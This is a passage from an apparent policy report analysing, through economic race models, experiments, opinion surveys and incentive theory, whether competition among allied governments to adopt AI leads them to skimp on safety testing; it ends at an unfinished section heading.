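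Without the prize for adopting first, neither country rushes. Each gets 40, 48, 50 or 45 depending only on when it adopts, so both adopt in year 2, which gives them 50. A rival alone doesn't make a country hurry, and neither do the technology's benefits, however large.

The timing of the first adoption also depends on the size of the prize. In this example, a prize below 2 changes nothing, one between 2 and 10 brings the first adoption forward by a year, and one above 10 brings it forward by two. Fudenberg and Tirole similarly found that when the gain from being first is small enough, both firms adopting late and together is an equilibrium. If countries that tie split the prize of 15, the outcome is slightly better, but both still adopt a year too soon, in year 1, and get 55.5 each.

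Doubt about the technology can also stop the race. In one of Hoppe's own models, the first adoption shows both firms whether the technology works. If success is likely enough, they race to adopt. If it is less likely, each prefers to wait for the other to try it, and the second mover does better. A small drop in the chance of success can therefore leave both firms better off, because they gain more from no longer racing than they lose from the worse odds. Ministers who announce an AI race rarely discuss the chance that the technology won't work, but governments that are unsure about AI have the same reason to wait.

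The evidence that real adopters pre-empt one another is mixed. Hoppe cites David Genesove's study of American newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses in the 1960s. Where one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt, as one would expect if fear of a rival drove purchases. But Massoud Karshenas and Paul Stoneman, who studied computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered.

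How well Fudenberg and Tirole's model fits a government depends on the goal. In the model, adoption is a single act that the rival can see. The UAE's promise to be first with AI agents comes fairly close to that, since a launch has a date. Britain's G7 goal is much further from it, because progress is the sum of thousands of purchases by firms and public bodies, and there is no single day on which ministers in London could see France "adopt AI". Haste of this kind is therefore more likely around a flagship launch than in routine purchases by hospitals and councils.

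### What earlier technologies show about speed and breadth

Kendall's historical argument for the G7 goal was about broad and deep adoption. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the case more fully in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues debated with him in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025). Ding argues that countries rise by widely spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that have uses in most parts of an economy. He thinks inventing these technologies or dominating one new industry matters less.

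In Ding's account, Britain led the first industrial revolution because mechanisation spread across its industries. The United States pulled ahead in the late nineteenth century by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, although Germany had the leading chemists. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy. The gains took decades to appear, and each time he gives much of the credit to training that produced large numbers of competent engineers, from night lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees.

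This supports wide use, which a country can achieve without starting first. Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, reads Ding somewhat differently. He summarizes Ding as saying that power shifts when a country adopts such a technology "more quickly than any other economy". On that reading, relative speed matters and Kendall's goal has some support. But that speed is the pace at which a technology spreads through a whole economy over a generation, so a country could start three years late, train more people and still win. Ding is also explaining power, which is relative, so the United States loses some if China gains on it. Benefits such as better hospital software are not relative in this way, because British patients lose nothing when Canadian hospitals improve theirs.

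The reviewers had other doubts. Drezner objected that general-purpose technologies are hard to identify until afterwards. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted Ding to say in advance which institutions spread technology well, rather than infer it from success. David Kang thought that Japan's smaller population and its reluctance to reform explained more than computers did. With so few cases, the effect of breadth is hard to separate from everything else happening in those countries.

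Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) offers a better test, because it measures separately when a technology arrived and how intensively people used it. Over two centuries, poor countries came closer to rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Differences in arrival explain a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use account for the divergence in the twentieth. So late arrival has held back incomes in the past. But the study compares rich countries with poor ones, which gives no reason to think that Britain would suffer if it adopted AI a year after Germany.

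Even supporters of Britain's goal tend to argue for broad adoption. Kieran Fernandes, head of Durham University's business school, welcomed the G7 ambition in 2026 but thought it achievable only if AI spread to smaller firms and to regions such as the north of England, and if management and skills improved. The CBI, an employers' group, argues in *The adoption decade* that Britain should adopt AI "fastest", but it would judge adoption by the difference it makes to people's lives, not by the number of pilots. It also thinks it is too early to see any benefit to GDP. It reports that the firms with the best returns redesigned their work around AI and trained their staff, which takes longer than buying a licence.

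### What people lose when a useful system comes late

Delay still does harm. Suppose a program helps a country's radiologists find 200 cancers a year that they would otherwise have found too late to treat well. If officials take 18 months longer than they need to approve it, 300 patients will miss that earlier diagnosis, and some will die as a result. A cheaper and better version in the third year won't help them. Similarly, a reading tutor that reaches schools in 2029 comes too late for a pupil who left in 2028. Taxpayers also keep funding the slow process that a good system would have replaced.

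The losses from delay are easy to ignore because the victims don't know they were harmed. A patient whose tumour a better program would have found never learns that the program was held up in procurement, while someone wrongly refused a benefit by a faulty program can complain, sue or talk to a newspaper. Officials who count only the harm they can see will therefore test programs for too long.

Small annual losses also add up. According to the CBI, British labour productivity grew by about 0.4% a year between 2008 and 2025, compared with about 1.3% in the United States. Over 17 years that comes to roughly 7% in Britain and 25% in the United States. If AI could close part of such a gap, a few years of needless delay would cost more than most failed government computer projects.

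Needless delays are not always easy to identify, though. Hoppe's example is the basic oxygen furnace, a much better way of making steel. Inventors developed it in 1949, but the first major American producer waited until 1964 to adopt it. By 1980 the furnace accounted for 80% of the country's steel capacity. Ulrich Doraszelski has argued that firms that seem too cautious in such cases may have been waiting sensibly for the technology to improve.

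The case for speed is a strong reason to drop any test whose results are worth less than the benefits lost by running it. If the ministry in the earlier example were already 95% sure that its system worked, buying at once would be worth 46 and waiting for the trial less than 43. The ministry could also reduce the loss from testing by giving the system to half its offices during the trial, so that half the public would benefit in the meantime. But whether Britain comes first or sixth in the G7 makes no difference to how much the 300 cancer patients lose. Their case is for adopting a good system as soon as the evidence justifies it, whatever other countries do.

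Other countries' progress does matter in one way, because somebody has to go first. Hoppe describes a model by Marco Mariotti in which the first firm to adopt a technology reveals to the others whether it is any good, so each would rather let another take the risk, and sometimes none ever adopts. If every G7 health ministry waited for another's trial results, patients in all seven countries would wait too. A country that adopts early, tests properly and publishes its results, including the failures, saves its allies time and money, and they would have good reason to reward it.

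## What race models and experiments predict about friendly competitors

In the models of adoption timing, a country decides only when to adopt. Economists and political scientists have also modelled races in which each competitor chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. Most of these race models were designed with very advanced AI development in mind, so some of their assumptions are a poor fit for a welfare office adopting AI. But they show why friends might race more safely than enemies, and what could cancel that advantage.

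### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

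A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team gains little by dropping its precautions, but if μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions always beats a fully careful one.

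If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams are in the same position. In equilibrium they therefore choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find s by considering a team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s on average, and losing to an equally careful team gives it s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more. The expected gain is εse/μ.
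- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(en). If μ is smaller than en, the chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). Otherwise every team chooses complete safety and the chance is zero.

With μ = 1, two enemies (e = 1) have a 1 − 1/2 = 50% chance of disaster. With e = 0.2, the chance is 1 − 1/1.4 = 29% for seven friends (the number of G7 members) and 1 − 1/5.4 = 81% for 27 friends (the number of EU member states).

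Friendliness does lower the risk, which would be 86% for seven enemies. But adding more teams can cancel the benefit. As teams join, the gain from cutting corners stays the same while the expected loss shrinks, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to cause the disaster through its own shortcuts. With e = 0.2, up to five friendly teams take no risk, but ten are as dangerous as two enemies. Merging teams therefore helps, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. If the 27 combined into five joint projects, the risk in the model would fall to zero.

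What the teams know about one another also matters. These are the chances of disaster at μ = 1, from the paper's formulas:

| Competitors | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 enemies (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 7 friends (e = 0.2) | 29% | 60% | 48% |
| 27 friends (e = 0.2) | 81% | 84% | 82% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close. With e = 0.2, a leader ahead by 0.2 or more is completely safe, but one ahead by 0.1 takes a 50% risk. Published rankings of countries by AI adoption provide this kind of information about competitors, so in this model they would make a race among friends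 more dangerous.

More competitors do not always mean more risk. When e is 0.5, μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

### Enmity without hostility

Enmity, e, measures only what a competitor loses when someone else wins, not hatred between them. If an AI company chooses Paris over London, Britain loses the jobs and the tax to its ally France, but it may lose nothing if a hostile country installs better hospital software. Allies that compete for the same investment could therefore have a higher e in an adoption race than adversaries that hardly trade with each other.

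The value of e also depends on how bad the disaster would be, because e compares the loss from being beaten with the loss from the disaster. Losing a company to Paris is trivial compared with human extinction, but much less so compared with a failed benefits system. Nobody has measured e for the G7, and 0.2 is only an illustration. At μ = 1, a race among seven countries is as dangerous as one between two outright enemies once e reaches about 0.29. For 27 countries, the threshold is about 0.07.

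μ is just as hard to quantify, but public buyers can at least see what it depends on. If a tax office wants AI to work through its old case files, how soon it can launch depends mostly on whether its records are clean and its staff capable. Skipping the tests would save a few weeks out of two years, so μ is high. μ is lower for a ready-made chatbot, which any ministry could switch on next week, because testing accounts for most of the delay and skipping it is the quickest way to get ahead. At μ = 0.5 the risk for the seven friends rises from 29% to 64%, and at μ = 1.4 it disappears. If a race among allies does lead to shortcuts, they should be most common with off-the-shelf products.

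### When the harm stays at home

The model's least realistic assumption for AI adoption is that a disaster hurts everyone equally. A badly tested benefits system in Italy would mostly harm people in Italy and barely affect Canadians.

To fit the model to this case, suppose that only the country that launches first is harmed if its system fails. The others, having lost the race, finish their tests and end up with a working system. They get 1 − e, because they missed the prize for being first. Winning is now worth s − (1 − e) more than losing, and the same reasoning as before puts the chance of failure at e − μ/n, or zero if that is negative.

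At μ = 1, the risk for two enemies is still 50%. But for seven friends with e = 0.2 it drops from 29% to 6%, and for 27 friends from 81% to 16%. The risk never exceeds e, however many countries compete. A country that holds back is safe from its neighbours' mistakes in this version, whereas in the original model a careful team could still suffer from another team's carelessness, so holding back did little to protect it.

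This is reassuring for races among allies, but it assumes that whoever decides to launch feels the full harm of a failure. A minister may get the credit for a launch and have moved to another job by the time the claimants win in court. If decision-makers feel only half the harm, the formula becomes 2e − μ/n, and the risk rises to 26% for the G7-sized group of friendly countries, almost back to the original figure, and to 36% for the group of 27. The danger of an adoption race may therefore depend more on whether officials answer for failures at home than on how friendly the countries are.

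Some harm crosses borders. One supplier may sell the same flawed product in ten countries, and a scandal over an AI system in the Netherlands could make Danes distrust a reliable one. Real adoption races probably fall between the two versions of the model, though closer to the one in which harm stays within the adopting country.

### What later models change

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a safer but weaker version, or use the most powerful version it can build. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, e.

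In the model, the effect of most factors on risk depends on the circumstances, but enmity only ever raises it. A state that is behind cuts corners on safety only if enmity is high and it is still close enough to have a chance of winning. In one example involving allies, the United States is developing a new weapon, and Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up, while Russia might. The example illustrates enmity and isn't evidence about British behaviour. It also concerns weapons, where allies lose little if a friend wins, whereas Britain might care more about losing AI companies to the United States.

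Stafford and his co-authors also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk, because states respond by using more powerful versions. In their example with e = 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, they can hold back. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% can therefore leave them worse off. The lower the enmity, the larger an improvement has to be before it reduces the overall risk. Friendly governments that develop better ways of checking AI might likewise give up part of the safety gain by using AI more boldly, which would be fine if the bolder uses were worth the risk.

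A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote more of it to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

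A health ministry has no such reason to join an adoption race. If it stays out, a faulty scan-reading program in a neighbouring country won't harm its patients. But in the model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower and spending more on safety leads its rivals to slow down too. This is one of the model's more hopeful results, and it may apply to allies. Governments that share treaties and auditors should find it easier than firms to make such commitments believable.

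In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about how the number of rivals affects risk. In the model, players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but the player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. Two rivals are the worst case. With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to change who wins, so each has less reason to loosen its restrictions.

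This result depends on how much the players value winning. Under Polborn's formula, two rivals are the most dangerous number as long as winning is worth less to a player than avoiding the catastrophe. If winning is worth eight times as much as avoiding it, four rivals are the most dangerous. Polborn suggests that the "catastrophe" could also be the social disruption that follows when countries rapidly adopt AI with too few restrictions. Because a milder catastrophe like this makes winning relatively more valuable, a larger group of allies could then be more dangerous than a pair.

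In the same model, all players choose the same restrictions in equilibrium, and the player most eager to win determines how loose they are. One reckless ally could therefore lower the standards of six careful ones, provided that the harm is shared.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment and can see what the other is doing. If they get ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. Fear of that disaster can hold both firms back without government intervention when the risk is high, but they race when it is low. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness therefore helps in this model but does harm in *Racing to the Precipice*, because these firms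 can react to each other, while Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once.

Allies adopting AI in public services share little danger, so by this logic fear of a common disaster won't restrain them. Tan's *The Suicide Region* also builds a model around catastrophe, to explain why the United States and China are investing faster when so much uncertainty should make them wait. None of these models was made for a race in which each country mainly risks hurting its own citizens.

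In race models that include enmity, a competitor takes fewer risks when it loses less from others winning. Modellers agree less about how the number of competitors affects risk. Whether seven allies are more dangerous than two depends on who suffers from a disaster, what the competitors know and how much they want to win.

### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people played such a race for money. The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

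In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

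Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would make them lose everything they had earned. Its probability rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60% chance of leaving with nothing. A player's Unsafe choices never exposed the rival to a setback, which makes the game more like AI adoption than the models with a shared disaster are.

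Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people who liked gambles to choose it more often. But people chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, and their taste for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict how often they chose it. The researchers added the 10% group later.

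The clearest other pattern was that people copied their rivals. When a player was level with a rival and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 80% to 90%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. These results are exploratory, and researchers who examine many patterns will usually find some by chance. It is still plausible that falling behind encourages risk-taking, because Fernández Domingos and Han note that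 people in earlier contest experiments often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how many of the Unsafe choices were due to competition. Unsafe also paid more in each round, which gave people a reason to choose it even if they didn't care about winning. A comparison group in which each person played alone, with a prize for reaching a certain distance, would have helped separate the two motives. The participants were not officials, and 44% were from South Africa.

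If the copying is real, it matters for allies because their ministries watch one another closely, attend the same summits and borrow one another's plans. Seeing a respected partner launch a system without a trial might make skipping the trial look normal. But ministries may also copy caution. In the game, players were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had played Safe.

### What voters want from a race

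A government might also cut testing because it thinks voters want their country to win the race. Most survey evidence suggests voters want safety at least as much.

In the broadest study, published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal put innovation or safety first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked at the national or international level. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

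Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States, and it was not statistically significant in China. If British ministers followed their voters, they would require a good deal of testing even as they tried to make the UK the fastest adopter in the G7.

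The preference was weaker among people with high incomes, a lot of education, and professional or managerial jobs. Senior officials mostly belong to this group, so they may be more willing than the public to trade safety for progress. However, the survey didn't cover what officials do, or whether people would still prefer safety if it meant a neighbouring country got ahead.

*Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from the Dutch algorithms and society research programme AlgoSoc, reports similar views from 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Respondents wanted governments to decide when AI is safe and opposed letting companies develop it without restrictions. But they thought only high-risk systems should be regulated, which would leave many ordinary purchases unregulated.

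American pollsters have asked directly about the trade-off between AI safety and staying ahead of a rival, but only with China as the rival. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters who were made to choose preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A month earlier, Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* on a poll in which safeguards were more popular than leading China in technology. A coalition of creative organisations that campaigns for limits on AI paid for that poll.

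RAND, an American research institute, surveyed 2,000 people for *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their worry about China leading that high. RAND didn't ask what respondents would give up for American leadership, so people who want it may still oppose dropping safety rules to get it. Respondents who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China, so their worry seems to come from how they see China rather than what they know about AI.

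Telling people about a race may not change their views much. Around 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this on Americans, in an experiment described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Some respondents read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning by Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning by Stephen Hawking that appealed to humanity's common good. A control group read no article. All respondents then said whether they wanted more spending on military AI and more cooperation with China.

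Most of the messages, including the nationalist one, had little effect. Musk's warning was the exception, lowering support for military spending by 27%. Respondents' answers on spending and cooperation were almost unrelated, and many saw no conflict between increasing both.

The lack of effects is weak evidence that race talk is harmless. Everyone in the study, including the control group, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the study compared different kinds of race talk with each other rather than with no race talk. The questions were about weapons and diplomacy, and public attitudes to AI may have changed in the eight years since.

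Fear of foreign competition affects people's views on at least one kind of domestic rule, antitrust law. In a survey experiment, *International Economic Relations and American Support for Antitrust Policy* found that Americans judging such laws were especially worried about putting their own companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. AI safety rules could prompt the same worry, and it might arise over French or Japanese competitors as well as Chinese ones.

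### The missing comparison of allies and adversaries

No published experiment appears to have compared how much safety people give up in an AI race against an ally with how much they give up against an adversary. The claim that friendly competition is less dangerous, or dangerous in a different way, so far rests on models and indirect evidence.

The nearest attempt is a small pilot study of 199 Americans, *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster by Yujin Zhang and Gary Ziwen Zu. They described a technology from the respondent's own country, a friendly country or a competing one, and asked whether the government should encourage or restrict its use. Support was higher for domestic technology. The results for foreign technology are inconsistent. Average support was higher for technology from friendly countries than from competitors, but the "friend"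 effect in the poster's statistical model is negative. Even a clear result would not show how thoroughly people want technology tested, because the study measured only whose technology they want to use.

*Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, has better evidence on this. In a British survey experiment, people choosing technology to buy favoured products from friendly countries. In Taiwan, people facing technological competition with an adversary became more willing to bear economic costs. The Taiwanese result fits the idea that an adversary makes people accept sacrifices, though Singer measured willingness to sacrifice money, not safety.

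The British result suggests that buyers who trust an ally may check its products less carefully, a danger the race models leave out. A hospital might demand a full trial of a Chinese diagnostic program but accept an American one on reputation. This could happen even when the buyer is in no hurry, so slowing down wouldn't prevent it.

Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply by adapting the game that Fernández Domingos and Han used. Some players would have a rival from a friendly country, some a rival from a hostile one, and some no rival. Within each group with a rival, some players would have more to lose than others. If Armstrong and his co-authors are right about enmity, how much players have to lose should affect how often they choose Unsafe, and the rival's nationality should matter only if it changes how much they mind losing. If players took more risks against a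 hostile rival even when they had no more to lose, the way ministers describe a race would matter in its own right. Ideally, some of the players would come from ministries that buy AI, since students and online volunteers have no experience of answering to auditors for a failed launch.

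## How speed targets and rankings change what officials do

A national goal affects testing only if it influences the people who decide when a system goes live. A director general will find it harder to ignore her own appraisal, or a published table that ranks her country below its neighbours, than a minister's speech about the G7.

### When speed is measured and care is not

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the employer can measure some tasks but not others. Because a worker's attention is limited, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For instance, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing.

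Holmstrom and Milgrom's closest example to AI adoption is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily tell whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure his attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without that attention, and that people do some work willingly for a flat fee and will divide this time between tasks as the employer asks. They prove that the owner should then offer no bonus for punctuality. For a flat fee, the builder puts some time into both punctuality and care. If there is any bonus, an hour spent on punctuality pays him more than an hour spent on care, so he stops taking care and the job is worth nothing.

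Officials usually care about their work, so a milder version fits them better. Suppose an official has ten hours a week for a new AI system. She spends h hours on rollout and the rest on testing. The value to the public is h × (10 − h), which is zero if she skips either one. She cares about this value, but she also gets p points of appraisal credit for each hour of rollout. She maximises h(10 − h) + ph, which gives h = (10 + p)/2 for p up to 10.

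| Credit per hour of rollout | Hours on rollout | Hours on testing | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The value is 25 − p²/4, so the harm from rewarding speed is small at first but grows quickly as the reward rises. If her minister also gives credit for testing, only the difference between the two rewards matters. If both earn 6 points, she returns to five hours of each. But testing is harder to see, and if her appraisers notice only half of it, she tests for three and a half hours. The value is then 22.75, which is still much better than the 16 she produces when only speed is rewarded.

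Rewarding speed can also do good. Suppose the official fears blame for a failed launch so much that each hour of testing feels worth 6 extra points to her. Without a speed target, she tests for eight hours and the value is only 16. A speed reward of 6 offsets this and brings the value back to 25. Ministers who think their civil servants are too cautious therefore have a coherent reason to reward speed, but the reward helps only if the ministers are right.

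The best reward also depends on whether the tasks compete. If the worker doesn't mind risk and the employer can measure only task 1, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward for task 1 is B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes additional effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly additional effort on task 2 gets harder. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be lower than B₁. When one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be higher. Testing competes with rollout if both need the same engineer in the same week, but it helps rollout if it finds faults that would otherwise stop the launch.

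One remedy in the paper is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A ministry could appraise its delivery team on meeting deadlines and keep its testers' pay and promotion independent of those deadlines. The testers would also need the power to delay a launch, or the delivery team could ignore them.

### The UAE's appraisal rule

The UAE has made speed part of officials' appraisals. According to the Dubai Media Office, for two years the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in implementing the new standards, their understanding of the technology and their mastery of AI tools. Speed is the easiest of these to measure because appraisers only need to check dates, and none of the criteria directly concerns whether the systems work.

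In a social media post quoted in Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026), the ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, gave a more balanced list: speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI. Quality could work like the credit for testing in the example if appraisers check a year later how many of an agent's decisions were wrong, because careful officials would then gain. But if appraisers count services launched and staff trained, they will reward much the same behaviour under "quality" as under speed.

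The phased rollout, the impact assessments and the guide that favours pilots could also stop a hurried director general from launching everything at once. But the announcement doesn't tie anyone's appraisal to them. A director general who cancels a project after a bad pilot has followed the guide but may still look slow. The cabinet could fix this by giving full credit in appraisals for a well-run trial that ends in cancellation.

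It is also unclear who will assess the project. The same taskforce is responsible for driving it forward and following up on it. Sheikh Mohammed expects AI itself to "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time", but a system's evaluation of its own work is not an independent review.

By May the taskforce's chairman, Mohammad Al Gergawi, was reporting that his team had begun identifying the requirements and mechanisms for the change. The Dubai Media Office's account of the briefing, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, does not mention testing or appraisals. The UAE has created an incentive to hurry, but there is no public record yet of an official changing a decision because of it. The British texts on the G7 goal contain no comparable appraisal rule.

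### What AI rankings count

A ranking can put pressure on a whole government, but the main AI rankings say little about whether public bodies use systems that work.

Some rankings measure readiness. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks nearly 200 governments in its Government AI Readiness Index, using evidence such as national strategies, infrastructure and skills. The Industrial Strategy Council's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption* reports a similar score for the public sector, built from 11 measures of governance, infrastructure and data, skills, and public services. Its sources include the number of AI start-ups in Crunchbase, a business database. The UK ranked first in the G7 overall and was behind the United States and Germany only on skills and education. A country could do well on such a score before its ministries had bought much AI, and if Britain chose this measure for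 its goal, it might already have met it.

Other rankings measure how many people use AI. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use it, and in January 2026 it ranked the UAE first. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe raises this share as much as a doctor who uses AI to read scans.

*Public Sector AI Adoption*, by the research company Public First, gives a closer view of what happens in government offices. It combines five indicators of how public sector workers experience AI at work, based on a survey of 3,335 workers in ten countries. The British sample was 345 people, of whom 136 worked in national government and 149 in local or regional government. With samples of that size, chance can move a percentage by about five points either way, so the order of two countries means little unless they are seven or eight points apart. Workers can also report only what they see,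 so a caseworker may like a tool without knowing that it makes more mistakes with disabled claimants.

A government may get a higher readiness score for having rules on responsible AI, but if one ministry skipped a trial, none of these measures would fall, and none would rise much. A single ministry has a tiny effect on a national figure, so a ranking gives its officials little reason to hurry unless someone above them turns it into targets for each department.

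Britain still hasn't said which measure it will use to judge whether it has met its G7 goal. Alongside the June funding package, it announced an institute under the economist Simon Johnson to track how AI is changing jobs, according to the UK Government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. The institute could produce useful evidence about the effects of AI, but its job isn't to rank G7 countries. If ministers later choose the share of firms that use any AI as the measure, the easiest way to raise Britain's ranking will be to hand out licences for AI tools.

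### How governments responded to the Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, shows how a prominent ranking can encourage governments to compete. A 2005 staff paper explained the appeal of a single rank: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". The following year, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia set a first-mover goal aimed partly at friendly neighbours, saying he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010 and no Middle Eastern country to have a better investment climate by 2007.

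Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that governments chose reforms strategically to improve their rank in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. Reforms sped up, on average, after the bank began publishing the ranks. A general fashion for deregulation could partly explain this, so they also ran an experiment with professional investors. A country's rank affected how the investors judged opportunities there, which gave governments a practical reason to care about it. In India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi used similar comparisons within the country to put pressure on officials, which is how a national rank can become an individual official's concern.

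Many of these reforms may have been good, since some permits only delay people. But the ranking largely equated good practice with saving time and money, so a government could improve its ranking by removing either a useless form or a useful inspection. Ranking countries by how fast they adopt AI would have the same defect.

The bank's data then turned out to be unreliable. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reported that investigators from the law firm WilmerHale found that the office of the bank's president had pressed staff to change the method to raise China's score. The bank was seeking more capital from its members at the time. China rose seven places to 78th in the 2018 edition, according to the finance magazine CFO. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, rejected the findings about her own role. The investigation also covered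 irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Azerbaijan, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*. The World Bank (2021) ended the ranking in September 2021.

Paul Romer was responsible for the 2017 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he recalls warning how easily someone could manipulate country rankings. The pressure over China's score came from inside the bank, so a ranking can go wrong even if no government falsifies its own figures. AI rankings have a related weakness, because some of the best usage data come from companies that sell AI.

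### American drug deadlines

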